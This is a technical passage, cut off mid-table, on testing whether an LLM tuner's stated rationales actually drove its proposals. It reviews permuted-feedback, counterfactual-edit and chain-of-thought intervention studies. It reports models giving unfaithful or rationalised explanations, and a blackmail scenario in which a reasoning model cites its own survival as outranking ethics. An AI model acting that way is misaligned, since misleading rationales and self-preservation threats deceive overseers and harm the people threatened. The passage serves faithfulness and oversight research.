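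The tuner chose 0.001 about twice as often when it saw the advection equation (80% of proposals) as when it saw Burgers' equation (39%), but it chose that value often in both cases. The researchers detected no effect on the other 11 settings. In Redko and colleagues' programming tasks, stating the size of the input had no measurable effect on the programs. An engineer should therefore check each claim that a setting suits the task separately, by changing the task description and seeing whether that setting changes.

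#### Action distance

To test the feedback, Chan and Mora Jimenez needed to measure the difference between two proposals, a and a′. They called their measure action distance:

d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (Σ |āⱼ − ā′ⱼ| + m)

The sum runs over the eight numeric settings, such as the learning rate, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The term m is the number of categorical settings, out of four, that differ between the two proposals. Categorical settings, such as the type of optimiser, have a short list of options. The distance is 0 if the proposals are identical and 1 if they differ as much as possible in every setting. A change in one categorical setting adds 1/12, or about 0.083, to the distance.

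Suppose that two proposals differ in only two settings. The first has a learning rate of 0.001 and a rollout length of 4, which is the number of steps ahead that the network has to predict in training. The second has a learning rate of 0.0005 and a rollout length of 8. The learning rate can range from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the rescaling uses logarithms:

- For 0.001, the rescaled value is (log₁₀ 0.001 + 5) / 3 = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.667.
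- For 0.0005, it is (log₁₀ 0.0005 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.699 / 3 ≈ 0.566.
- The difference is about 0.100.
- Rollout length is categorical, because the only options are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the change from 4 to 8 counts as 1.
- The other ten settings contribute 0, so d ≈ (0.100 + 1) / 12 ≈ 0.092.

Almost all of this distance comes from the rollout length. Halving the learning rate adds about 0.008, and even a tenfold change would add only 0.028. An engineer who cares most about the learning rate should therefore look at it separately or give it more weight in the formula.

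#### Replaying decisions with reassigned scores

Chan and Mora Jimenez replayed decisions from 18 logged runs, three for each of six tasks. They picked three decisions from each run, one each from near the beginning, middle and end. For each decision, they rebuilt the tuner's input, reassigned the past scores and updated any summaries that depended on them. They then regenerated the proposal five times and measured its distance from the logged one. They didn't train any networks, so an engineer can run a similar test for the price of the model calls.

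A changed proposal might be a reaction to the edited text rather than to the scores' values. As a control, the researchers rewrote each score in scientific notation without changing its value, for example from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2. This altered more characters than the reassignment did, but the proposals changed no more than when the tuner received the original input again.

Reassigning the scores changed the proposals. The median distance was 0.085 greater than in the notation control, about the size of one categorical change, and the effect was positive in all 18 runs. When the researchers moved each trial's training curves together with its score, the effect was nearly as large, at 0.080 compared with repeating the original input, so a mismatch between scores and curves can't explain it.

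For their statistical test, the researchers reduced the 18 runs to one median effect for each of the six tasks. If reassignment made no difference, each effect would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance of six positive effects would be (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 0.016. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with six tasks. Treating all the replayed decisions as independent would have produced a much smaller p-value, but decisions from the same run are not independent.

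The effect was larger for some settings than for others. The table shows how often each categorical setting differed from the logged proposal.

| Setting | Original input repeated | Scores reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout length | 14.4% | 49.6% |
| Type of loss used in training | 15.9% | 40.4% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| Optimiser | 6.3% | 7.8% |

The choice of optimiser hardly changed with the scores, although Chan and Mora Jimenez did not test each setting for significance. If such a tuner said it kept an optimiser because of its good results, that reason would be doubtful, even though the scores clearly affected the proposal as a whole. Rationales usually give reasons for particular settings, so an engineer should check the results for those settings as well as the total distance.

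The study covers one model and two fairly simple equations. The paper also stresses that it doesn't show whether the tuner's responses were sensible or whether they improved the final network.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Gupta and colleagues found no effect of shuffling, while Chan and Mora Jimenez found one in every run. The newer model probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. Gupta and colleagues counted hits at the end of the search, and Chan and Mora Jimenez measured changes in the next proposal, which need not make it better or worse.

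Suppose swapping the losses in the invented example makes the tuner propose 0.03 with depth 3 instead of 0.003 with depth 4, and both networks reach a loss of 0.19. A test of final performance would show no effect, even though the swap changed which network the tuner proposed. The same could have happened in the gene experiments, because two completely different batches of genes can contain the same number of hits. *FGSS-BO*, a tuning system with its own permutation control, also showed no clear difference in final performance (*FGSS-BO*, 2026).

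The two measures are easy to confuse. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) wrote that an agent passes Gupta and colleagues' test "only if its selections change" when someone shuffles the labels. But Gupta and colleagues didn't report whether the selections changed. They showed only that the feedback didn't help the agents find more hits, which doesn't show that the agents ignored it.

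The change in the tuner's next proposal is a better measure for judging a rationale than final performance, because a rationale is supposed to explain a proposal and not the final score. Measuring that change also takes much less compute, since a full search on shuffled feedback requires training a network for every trial. Final performance is the right measure for deciding whether to show the tuner its results.

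### What a changed proposal says about the rationale

If reassigning the scores changes the proposal, then the scores influenced the choice, and the tuner wasn't relying only on its prior. But the rationale may still be wrong about how the scores influenced the choice.

Suppose the invented tuner takes the best configuration so far and lowers its learning rate. With the true losses, it starts from trial A, keeps the depth of 4 and lowers the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003. With the swapped losses, it starts from trial B, keeps the depth of 3 and lowers the learning rate from 0.03 to perhaps 0.01. The proposal changes, so the tuner passes the test. But its choice doesn't depend on overshooting, because it would lower the learning rate in either case. This rule also explains why the depth went back to 4, which the rationale didn't.

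If the proposal doesn't change, a rationale that relies on the scores becomes doubtful, but an engineer should consider other explanations first. The tuner might treat a difference of 0.022 as noise, or it might propose a low learning rate because neither trial had used one. Replaying decisions from several points in several runs makes such explanations less likely to account for the whole result.

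A useful addition would be to compare the rationales as well as the configurations. This is a suggestion for a procedure, not a published finding. Planted-cue tests, which add a hint to the input and check whether the model admits to using it, also compare a choice with its explanation. The permuted-feedback test can do so with the scores already in the log:

1. Pick a logged decision whose rationale relies on past scores, and remove old rationales and any other text that reveals the true scores.
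2. Regenerate the reply ten times with the true scores, ten times with reassigned scores and ten times with the true scores in a different notation.
3. Record each configuration. For each rationale, note which trial it treats as better and which setting it holds responsible. Whoever does this should not know which version of the history produced the reply.
4. Check whether the configurations and the rationales changed more under reassignment than under the change of notation.

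| Configuration | Rationale | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The scores affected both, but the rationale may still be wrong about how they affected the choice. |
| Changes | Stays the same | The scores affected the choice, and the rationale doesn't reflect this. |
| Stays the same | Changes | The tuner fits its explanation to the scores, but not its choice. |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The scores affected neither, so the rationale shouldn't cite them. |

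The third row is the most important to look for, because those rationales would look especially convincing in a log. In the invented example, the tuner might choose 0.003 with the true losses and say that the higher learning rate made training overshoot. With the swapped losses, it might choose 0.003 again but say that trial A's deeper network needs smaller steps. Each explanation fits the history the tuner saw, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

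One such case doesn't prove that the rationales are unfaithful, since different evidence can support the same choice. But if the tuner keeps proposing the same configurations while its explanations change to match whatever scores it sees, the explanations can't be determining its proposals.

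## Testing whether the stated reason drove the choice

Reassigning the scores shows whether the tuner used them, but most rationales contain more specific claims. In the invented example, the tuner gives one fact, the higher learning rate in trial B, as its reason for proposing 0.003. To check this, an engineer has to work out from the tuner's behaviour which fact drove the proposal, then compare it with the one in the rationale. Researchers have done this for simpler decisions, in which a language model chooses between two options.

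### Inferring the driver from many choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. A drug, for instance, had ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the drug that would give patients the better outcome over five years. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model replied with its choice and the attribute it named as most important, as in "A. Safety."

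Each theme had 400 training problems and 100 test problems. Freedman and Toni showed each model every problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and which option was called A, and sampled three replies to each version. This gave 4,800 training replies and 1,200 test replies for each model and theme.

They then fitted a logistic regression to the training choices. It estimates the probability p that the model chooses option A from a weighted sum:

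log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is A's rating on attribute j minus B's, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The weight βⱼ measures how much that attribute counts in the model's choices, and the product βⱼdⱼ is its contribution to a single choice. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

The following invented case has three attributes and a β₀ of zero.

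| Attribute | Weight | A's rating minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Safety | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, which gives option A a probability of about 62%. Safety has the largest contribution in absolute value, but it favours B, so it can't be the reason for choosing A. Efficacy drives the choice, though its contribution is only 0.1 larger than that of adherence.

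If the two drugs had equal efficacy, the sum would be −0.4 and A's probability would fall to 40%. If they had equal adherence instead, A's probability would fall to 43%. Either change would make B the more likely choice, so a rationale that gave adherence as the reason would hardly be misleading.

### How often models named the driver

The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test problems. A simpler rule that gave every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the models must have weighted the attributes unequally and fairly consistently. But the attribute they named matched the one inferred to have driven the choice in only 61.0% of replies.

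Part of this gap comes from how Freedman and Toni defined the driver. It always supports the option the regression predicts, but the model chose the other option in 19.6% of replies. A model that chooses B and gives a reason for B can't match a driver that favours A. If none of those replies matched, the match rate among the rest was 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%. However, some of the matches were easy, because when the chosen option is better on only one attribute, that attribute is the only sensible reason to give.

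The models weren't naming attributes at random. In two control versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in at most 0.3% of replies, and the regression identified them as the driver in at most 1.6%.

Each model family appeared in a non-thinking and a thinking setting. For the two GPT-5 models, this meant minimal or low reasoning effort. The table shows averages over the three themes.

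| Model | Driver named, non-thinking | Driver named, thinking | Choices predicted, non-thinking | Choices predicted, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.8% | 63.5% | 82.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 69.0% | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.3% | 43.6% | 77.1% | 65.3% |

Thinking raised the match rate in every theme for three of the four families. This makes sense, because the non-thinking models gave their reasons only after choosing.

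Ministral showed the opposite change, but its result is hard to interpret. Its thinking version was a separately trained model, and the regression predicted that version's choices much less accurately. That made the inferred drivers less reliable, so the fall may have more to do with the regression than with Ministral's stated reasons.

Asking for more detail didn't help overall. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model to score every attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, almost the same as before. Across repeated versions of a problem, the highest-scoring attribute was more consistent than the models' one-word reasons, but it was no more likely to be the driver. A tuner may therefore give the same wrong reason every time.

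### Can the inferred driver be trusted?

The regression infers the driver rather than measuring it in the model's computation. It assumes that contributions add up, that a step from low to medium counts as much as one from medium to high, and that the weights are the same in every problem. When Freedman and Toni relaxed these assumptions with two more flexible statistical models, the match rates were 60.9% and 60.5%. Any two of the three methods agreed on the driver in at least 93% of cases, so the choice of method explains little of the disagreement with the stated reasons.

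A more direct check is to change an attribute and see whether the choice changes. In three combinations of model and theme, all non-thinking, the researchers found 314 cases in which the stated attribute differed from the inferred driver. They reran each problem with one of the two attributes either hidden or set to medium for both options. The table shows how often the choice flipped.

| Change to the problem | Applied to the inferred driver | Applied to the stated attribute |
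|---|---|---|
| Removed | 186 (59.2%) | 113 (36.0%) |
| Set to medium for both options | 187 (59.6%) | 96 (30.6%) |

The regression was therefore a better guide to what mattered than the models' own reasons. The stated attribute may often have mattered too, but some of these flips are noise. In the main experiment, two replies to the same problem with unchanged ratings agreed on the choice only 73% of the time. That figure includes other models and changes of order, so the disagreement rate can't simply be subtracted from the flip rates. Noise should affect both columns about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

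A fairer criticism of the 61.0% figure is that one word can't express a close trade-off. Freedman and Toni sorted the replies by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. The stated attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and in 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches are therefore close trade-offs, like the one between efficacy and adherence above. The 11.0% is more worrying, because in those cases the model named a lesser factor when one attribute clearly dominated.

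Asking a model for a reason can affect its choice, an objection to self-explanations that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also raises. This matters little here, because Freedman and Toni fitted the regression to choices the models made when they were also asked for a reason.

The problems are also synthetic. The researchers got similar results when two of the models chose between hospital cybersecurity plans, each described by six attributes. The regression predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of the models' choices, and the attribute a model stated matched the one that drove its choice in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases. But these plans were also invented and had tidy ratings. A tuner, by contrast, chooses from a continuous range of values, and its own earlier choices produced the history it uses as evidence.

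### What explanations include and leave out

Models may explain their choices more accurately when they can report weights instead of a single reason. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 imaginary characters would. One character, for example, chose between flats using random weights for features such as ceiling height. The training data contained the choices but not the weights, and because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense.

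The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and asked the models to report them. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Further training on accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people's reports are imperfect too, with average correlations between reported and estimated weights ranging from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. A model's report can therefore contain real information about its choices, but a correlation of 0.5 means that the reported weights account for only a quarter of the variation in the estimated ones.

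An average can also hide a systematic omission. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each fact in a question affected a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited that fact. In one medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect. The study tested older models, but the same pattern is worth looking for in a tuner, because a fact that rationales always omit may be easier to find and fix than a generally low match rate.

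### Judges that rationalise

Rationalising means giving a persuasive reason for a choice that something else drove. Researchers have studied this in language-model judges, which compare two texts, pick the better one and explain why. Judges are convenient to test because a researcher can change a label attached to a text without changing the text.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) told six language-model judges that one of two texts was from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku compared short stories, the swap caused a 71-percentage-point change in how often it chose the first story. Its explanations never mentioned the dates.

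A rationale can also make the opposite error and cite a fact that didn't drive the choice. When Qwen3-235B compared factual answers, its explanations mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity 46% of the time, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only three points. An engineer should count these errors as well as omissions of facts that did drive the choice.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked more closely at what happens to the explanation. They gave five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries of a document, and they differed only in wording. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

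- no labels
- labels identifying one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, extractive program
- the same labels the wrong way round
- a credible-looking badge that carried no information
- the wrong labels, followed by the right ones after the judge had given its verdict

Without labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 cases. With labels, it preferred summary 1 every time, and with the uninformative badge, in 960 cases. When the labels were reversed, it still preferred summary 1 in 800 cases. If it had simply favoured the language-model label, reversing the labels should have moved it towards summary 2. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but it isn't clear how. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

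The explanations changed even when the verdicts didn't. Explanations with and without labels differed by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). This may exaggerate the problem, because a judge can give the same reason in different words. A more telling measure is how often the wording moved towards the label, which was about 43% of the time for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than about 10% for the other three judges.

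Tapwal and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to ask judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This wasn't enough, because Mistral-7B, given that instruction, preferred summary 1 in 206 cases without labels and in 920 with them.

The other remedy worked much better. The judge first wrote notes with quotations as evidence, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and gave its verdict last. Gemma-2-9B called 937 pairs a tie without labels and 925 with them. These ties were reasonable, since two human annotators who checked 100 sampled pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a tuner has to propose something, so we learn little from the experiment about whether collecting evidence first would keep a tuner's choices stable.

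### Applying the test to a tuner

None of these studies tested a tuner, so this procedure is a suggestion. It is better to replay logged decisions, changing one displayed fact at a time, than to fit a regression to the log of past trials. The regression would be much weaker than Freedman and Toni's method. They drew the attributes at random, so each one varied separately from the others. In a tuning log, the learning rate, the best loss and the length of the history may all change together as the run proceeds, and a regression can't separate their effects.

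Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Would this change your answer?* to explain odd behaviour in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and said that a function called with the values 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. The names therefore helped cause the error, which the researchers established without asking the model for a reason.

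For a tuner, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Pick logged decisions from several runs and from different points in each run.
2. For each decision, list the facts that the rationale cites and some rivals that it doesn't, such as the order of the trials or the allowed range.
3. Make one edited input per fact. As in the permuted-feedback test, no other text may reveal the original value.
4. Regenerate the reply many times from each edited input and equally often from the original. Keep the request for a rationale in all of them.
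5. Find the edit that changes the proposal most, looking at each setting separately. Check which facts the rationales cite in the replies to the original input.
6. Report how often the cited fact is the driver, and give separate figures for close and clear cases.

In the running example, suppose the task description allows learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.003, so the tuner may simply be proposing the midpoint. The engineer replays each version 30 times and counts how often the tuner proposes a learning rate below 0.005. The results below are invented.

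| Change to the input | Proposals below 0.005 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 |
| Trial B's learning rate changed from 0.03 to 0.01 | 21 of 30 |
| Trial B's depth changed from 3 to 4 | 23 of 30 |
| Trial B's loss changed from 0.215 to 0.193 | 19 of 30 |
| Trials listed in reverse order | 23 of 30 |
| Allowed range changed to 0.001–0.1 | 6 of 30 |

When trial B's learning rate is changed to 0.01, the rationale has no higher learning rate to cite, yet the tuner still usually proposes a value below 0.005. When the range is changed so that its midpoint is 0.01, most of the low proposals disappear, although 0.003 is still allowed. Of the facts tested, the range therefore drove the choice. If 27 of the 30 original rationales mention overshooting and none mentions the range, they don't give the actual reason for the choice.

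The test can identify the cause of a choice only if that cause is on the engineer's list. If none of the edits had changed the proposal, the most likely explanation would be the model's prior or a fact nobody thought to edit.

#### How many replays it takes

The engineer needs more replays to detect a smaller difference. If each version gets n replays, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares is at most about 1.96 × √(0.5/n).

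| Replays per version | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±44 percentage points |
| 30 | ±25 percentage points |
| 100 | ±14 percentage points |
| 200 | ±10 percentage points |

Ten replays are enough to notice when the model goes from nearly always making a proposal to almost never making it. Thirty can establish the 60-point effect of the range in the example, but not whether the 17-point effect of the loss is real. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 replies per version for their evaluation and 10 for training data, to save compute. They counted a shift of at least 50 points as an effect and one of 15 points or less as no effect, and excluded the cases in between from their evaluation. An engineer could use the same thresholds and call the cases in between unresolved.

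The example needs six versions of one decision, each replayed 30 times, for a total of 180 replies. Testing 50 decisions this way would take 9,000 replies, or 3,000 if each version were replayed ten times. Karvonen and colleagues paid roughly $1 to $2 for a complete investigation with 5 to 15 edits, though testing a tuner with a long history or reasoning trace could cost more.

Estimating how often rationales are right requires testing many decisions, rather than replaying one decision more times. With 50 decisions and a match rate of about 61%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points even if we knew exactly what drove each one. It would be wider if many of the decisions came from the same run. Matton and colleagues needed fewer replies because they assumed that similar facts have effects of similar size across questions, which let them pool the data. An engineer could likewise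 pool all edits to past learning rates.

When an engineer compares the noisy effects of several edits, the largest will tend to look larger than it is. Once an edit appears to reveal what drove the choice, the engineer should confirm the result with new replays rather than the replays used to select that edit.

#### Edits that mislead

Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when two facts support the same proposal. Suppose trial B's higher learning rate did badly and 0.003 is the midpoint of the range, and either fact alone would lead the tuner to propose 0.003. If the engineer changes each fact separately, the proposal stays the same and both look irrelevant. The engineer can check for this by changing them together. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

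Removing a fact can also change a model's answer differently than replacing it does. One of the researchers' questions described a rich man and a low-income man and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 nearly always declined to choose. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, so mentioning wealth had been making it cautious. When they instead swapped which man was rich, the man who had asked for help became the rich one, and GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick him, which revealed a bias.

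The rationale about overshooting is about trial B's learning rate, so the engineer should change that value to test whether it affects the model's choice. Deleting the trial would instead test whether having a second result matters.

The engineer should also hold the history of past trials fixed. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) withheld the task description for whole runs. This could have changed both the starting points and the later decisions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Replaying a single decision avoids the problem because every version starts from the same history.

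The engineer can also ask the tuner which change to its input would have led to a different proposal, then replay the decision with that change to see whether the prediction holds. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at finding edits that changed their decisions. But when the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits looked more like the ones people would choose and were less likely to change the decision. A suggested edit therefore needs to be tested even when it looks right.

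## Testing whether the proposal depends on the written reasoning

Editing the history shows which facts drove a proposal, but not whether the tuner's written rationale affected it. To test that, an engineer can keep the input fixed, edit the rationale and regenerate the configuration. This works only if the tuner writes the rationale before the configuration.

### Editing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard edits. They had a language model with 175 billion parameters reason step by step about multiple-choice questions. They then changed the reasoning in four ways and asked for the answer again:

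- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence, or removed it altogether.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the beginning without seeing the question, and let the original model continue.
- They replaced the reasoning with filler, in the form of repeated dots.

In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it arrived at 6% and chose 4.67%, since 6% wasn't an option. The question still said 24%, so the model had followed the edited reasoning rather than the question.

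How much the reasoning mattered depended on the task. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models also depended less on the reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

The filler didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come from extra computation alone. Rewording barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the model's choice of words didn't contain hidden useful information.

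Written reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. In tuning, it may likewise affect the model's proposals without improving them.

### How the edits can mislead

A model may give the same answer after its reasoning is edited because it corrected the error. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models and sampled eight continuations after each edit. The models usually still reached the right answer, even when the edit inserted a false fact or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", often helped them recover. Rewording the traces removed many of these expressions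 and, unlike in the older experiment, reduced accuracy.

An answer may also change because the edit disrupted the format. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides when to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Decisions were closer to the original ones with the first half of the original reasoning than with the filler. The content therefore had a modest effect, which would have been exaggerated if measured by the cut alone. Zaman and Srivastava use a single "..." as filler because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

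If replacing the rationale changes the proposal, the model may only be copying the new rationale's conclusion. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that replacing a navigation model's reasoning changed its decisions. But the reasoning included conclusions such as "turn right", and the model might have copied those words without following the argument. In tuning, a model could likewise copy the value from a rationale that ends with "so I will try 0.003".

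Finally, a sentence written by the researcher may have less effect than one the model wrote itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used fictional scenarios in which a model could threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed thoughts such as doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces had little effect on the final decision. When they instead regenerated the text until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the threats stopped completely.

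| Edit | The configuration stays the same | The configuration changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The tuner didn't need the missing part. | The missing part mattered, or the cut disrupted the reply. |
| Insert an error | The tuner didn't need that statement, or it corrected the error. | The statement mattered. |
| Reword the text | The exact wording didn't matter. | The wording mattered, or the rewording changed the meaning. |
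| Replace the text with filler | The tuner didn't need the text. | The text mattered, or the filler disrupted the reply. |
| Use another trial's reasoning | The tuner didn't need the text, or it disregarded reasoning that didn't fit. | The text mattered, and the tuner may follow reasoning that doesn't fit the history. |

### Text that matters but omits the cause

Even if editing the written reasoning changes the configuration, the reasoning may not mention what led the tuner to write it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and put it in a prompt without the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, which shows that the hint had influenced the answer through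 reasoning that didn't mention it.

Something similar could happen in the invented example. If 0.003 is the midpoint of the allowed range, the range might make the tuner more likely to write about overshooting, and writing that sentence might make it more likely to propose 0.003. Editing the sentence would then change the proposal, even though the sentence doesn't mention the range.

A reasoning model may also follow its trace and then give a different explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Into each trace, they inserted a thought about leaving out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The share of lists that included the obvious choice fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the wording.

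When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often gave an unrelated reason. If the inserted thought had a reasonable-sounding justification, Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. The rates were much lower when the justification was hatred of humans. So even if an engineer finds that the trace affects the configuration, the short rationale may not report what was in the trace.

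### Steps that look important

A long trace may contain hundreds of sentences, and reading it is a poor way to find the ones that matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step as its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model adds step a. Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by generating 50 continuations from each point.

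In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about mistakes it might have made. The probability of reaching its final answer didn't change after the sentence about a possible error in the problem setup, but it rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, after the one about a possible error in the coordinates of a point. The two sentences would look about equally important to a reader.

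Such steps were rare. With Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of its steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text. The best judge scored about one ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training the judges helped, but for solutions with correct answers they still reached only 10% to 20% of the achievable score.

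These results come from small models solving mathematics problems, and the readers were language models rather than people. But Macar and colleagues found a similar gap for stated motives. In their blackmail scenario, reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing this idea from the reasoning had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader would naturally take it as the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. The researchers sometimes had to regenerate the text several times to remove an idea, because the model brought it up again later.

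A reasoning step can have a low advantage and still affect the proposal. Suppose the invented tuner almost always writes that the learning rate is the problem. That sentence has an advantage near zero, because the tuner would have written something similar anyway. Replacing it with a sentence that says the depth is the problem could still change the proposal. To test whether the proposal depends on the stated reason, an engineer should therefore replace the sentence, not just regenerate it.

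### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A model may keep writing about a decision after it has effectively made it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final multiple-choice answer in three ways:

- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.
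- They cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately.
- They had another language model read the trace so far and report any answer it indicated.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, so reasoning seems to have contributed more to the answers on harder questions.

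For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Expressions of backtracking or reconsideration were about half as common per step in these traces as in the others. Such expressions are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence.

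Proposing a common learning rate may be more like recalling a fact than solving a hard science question. If so, a tuner could write several paragraphs about overshooting after it was already almost certain to propose 0.003. An engineer who can edit the trace can check this by cutting it off at several points, making the tuner propose a configuration at each one, and noting when the proposals stop changing. The choice didn't depend on the text after that point, though that text could still be an accurate explanation, since it might describe the considerations that settled the choice earlier.

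### Correct reasoning, different action

A model can also reason correctly and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a multi-armed bandit, a problem modelled on a row of slot machines. The model chose among coloured buttons 50 times. Each button gave random rewards around its own unknown average, so the model had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others to learn about them.

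The upper confidence bound, or UCB, is a standard way to strike this balance. In a simple version that Schmied and colleagues used in examples for training, the formula is:

UCB(a) = m(a) + √(1 / n(a))

m(a) is the average reward from button a so far, and n(a) is the number of times the model has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses. In one example, red had an average of 1.13 after three presses, so its value was 1.13 + √(1/3) ≈ 1.71. Green had an average of 0.54 after four presses, so its value was 0.54 + √(1/4) = 1.04. The algorithm chooses the button with the highest value, and it treats an untried button's value as infinite.

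The researchers instructed Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values, which involved a logarithm, and act on them. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest value to the correct button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They reported that 87% of rationales were correct in the main text, but 89% in an appendix.

The model often didn't follow these rationales. The table uses figures from the 2026 version of the paper, where Schmied and colleagues break down all of the model's actions. Correct rationales account for about 90% of the total.

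| Action after a correct rationale | Share of all actions | Share of actions after correct rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the button with the highest UCB value | 21.6% | 24% |
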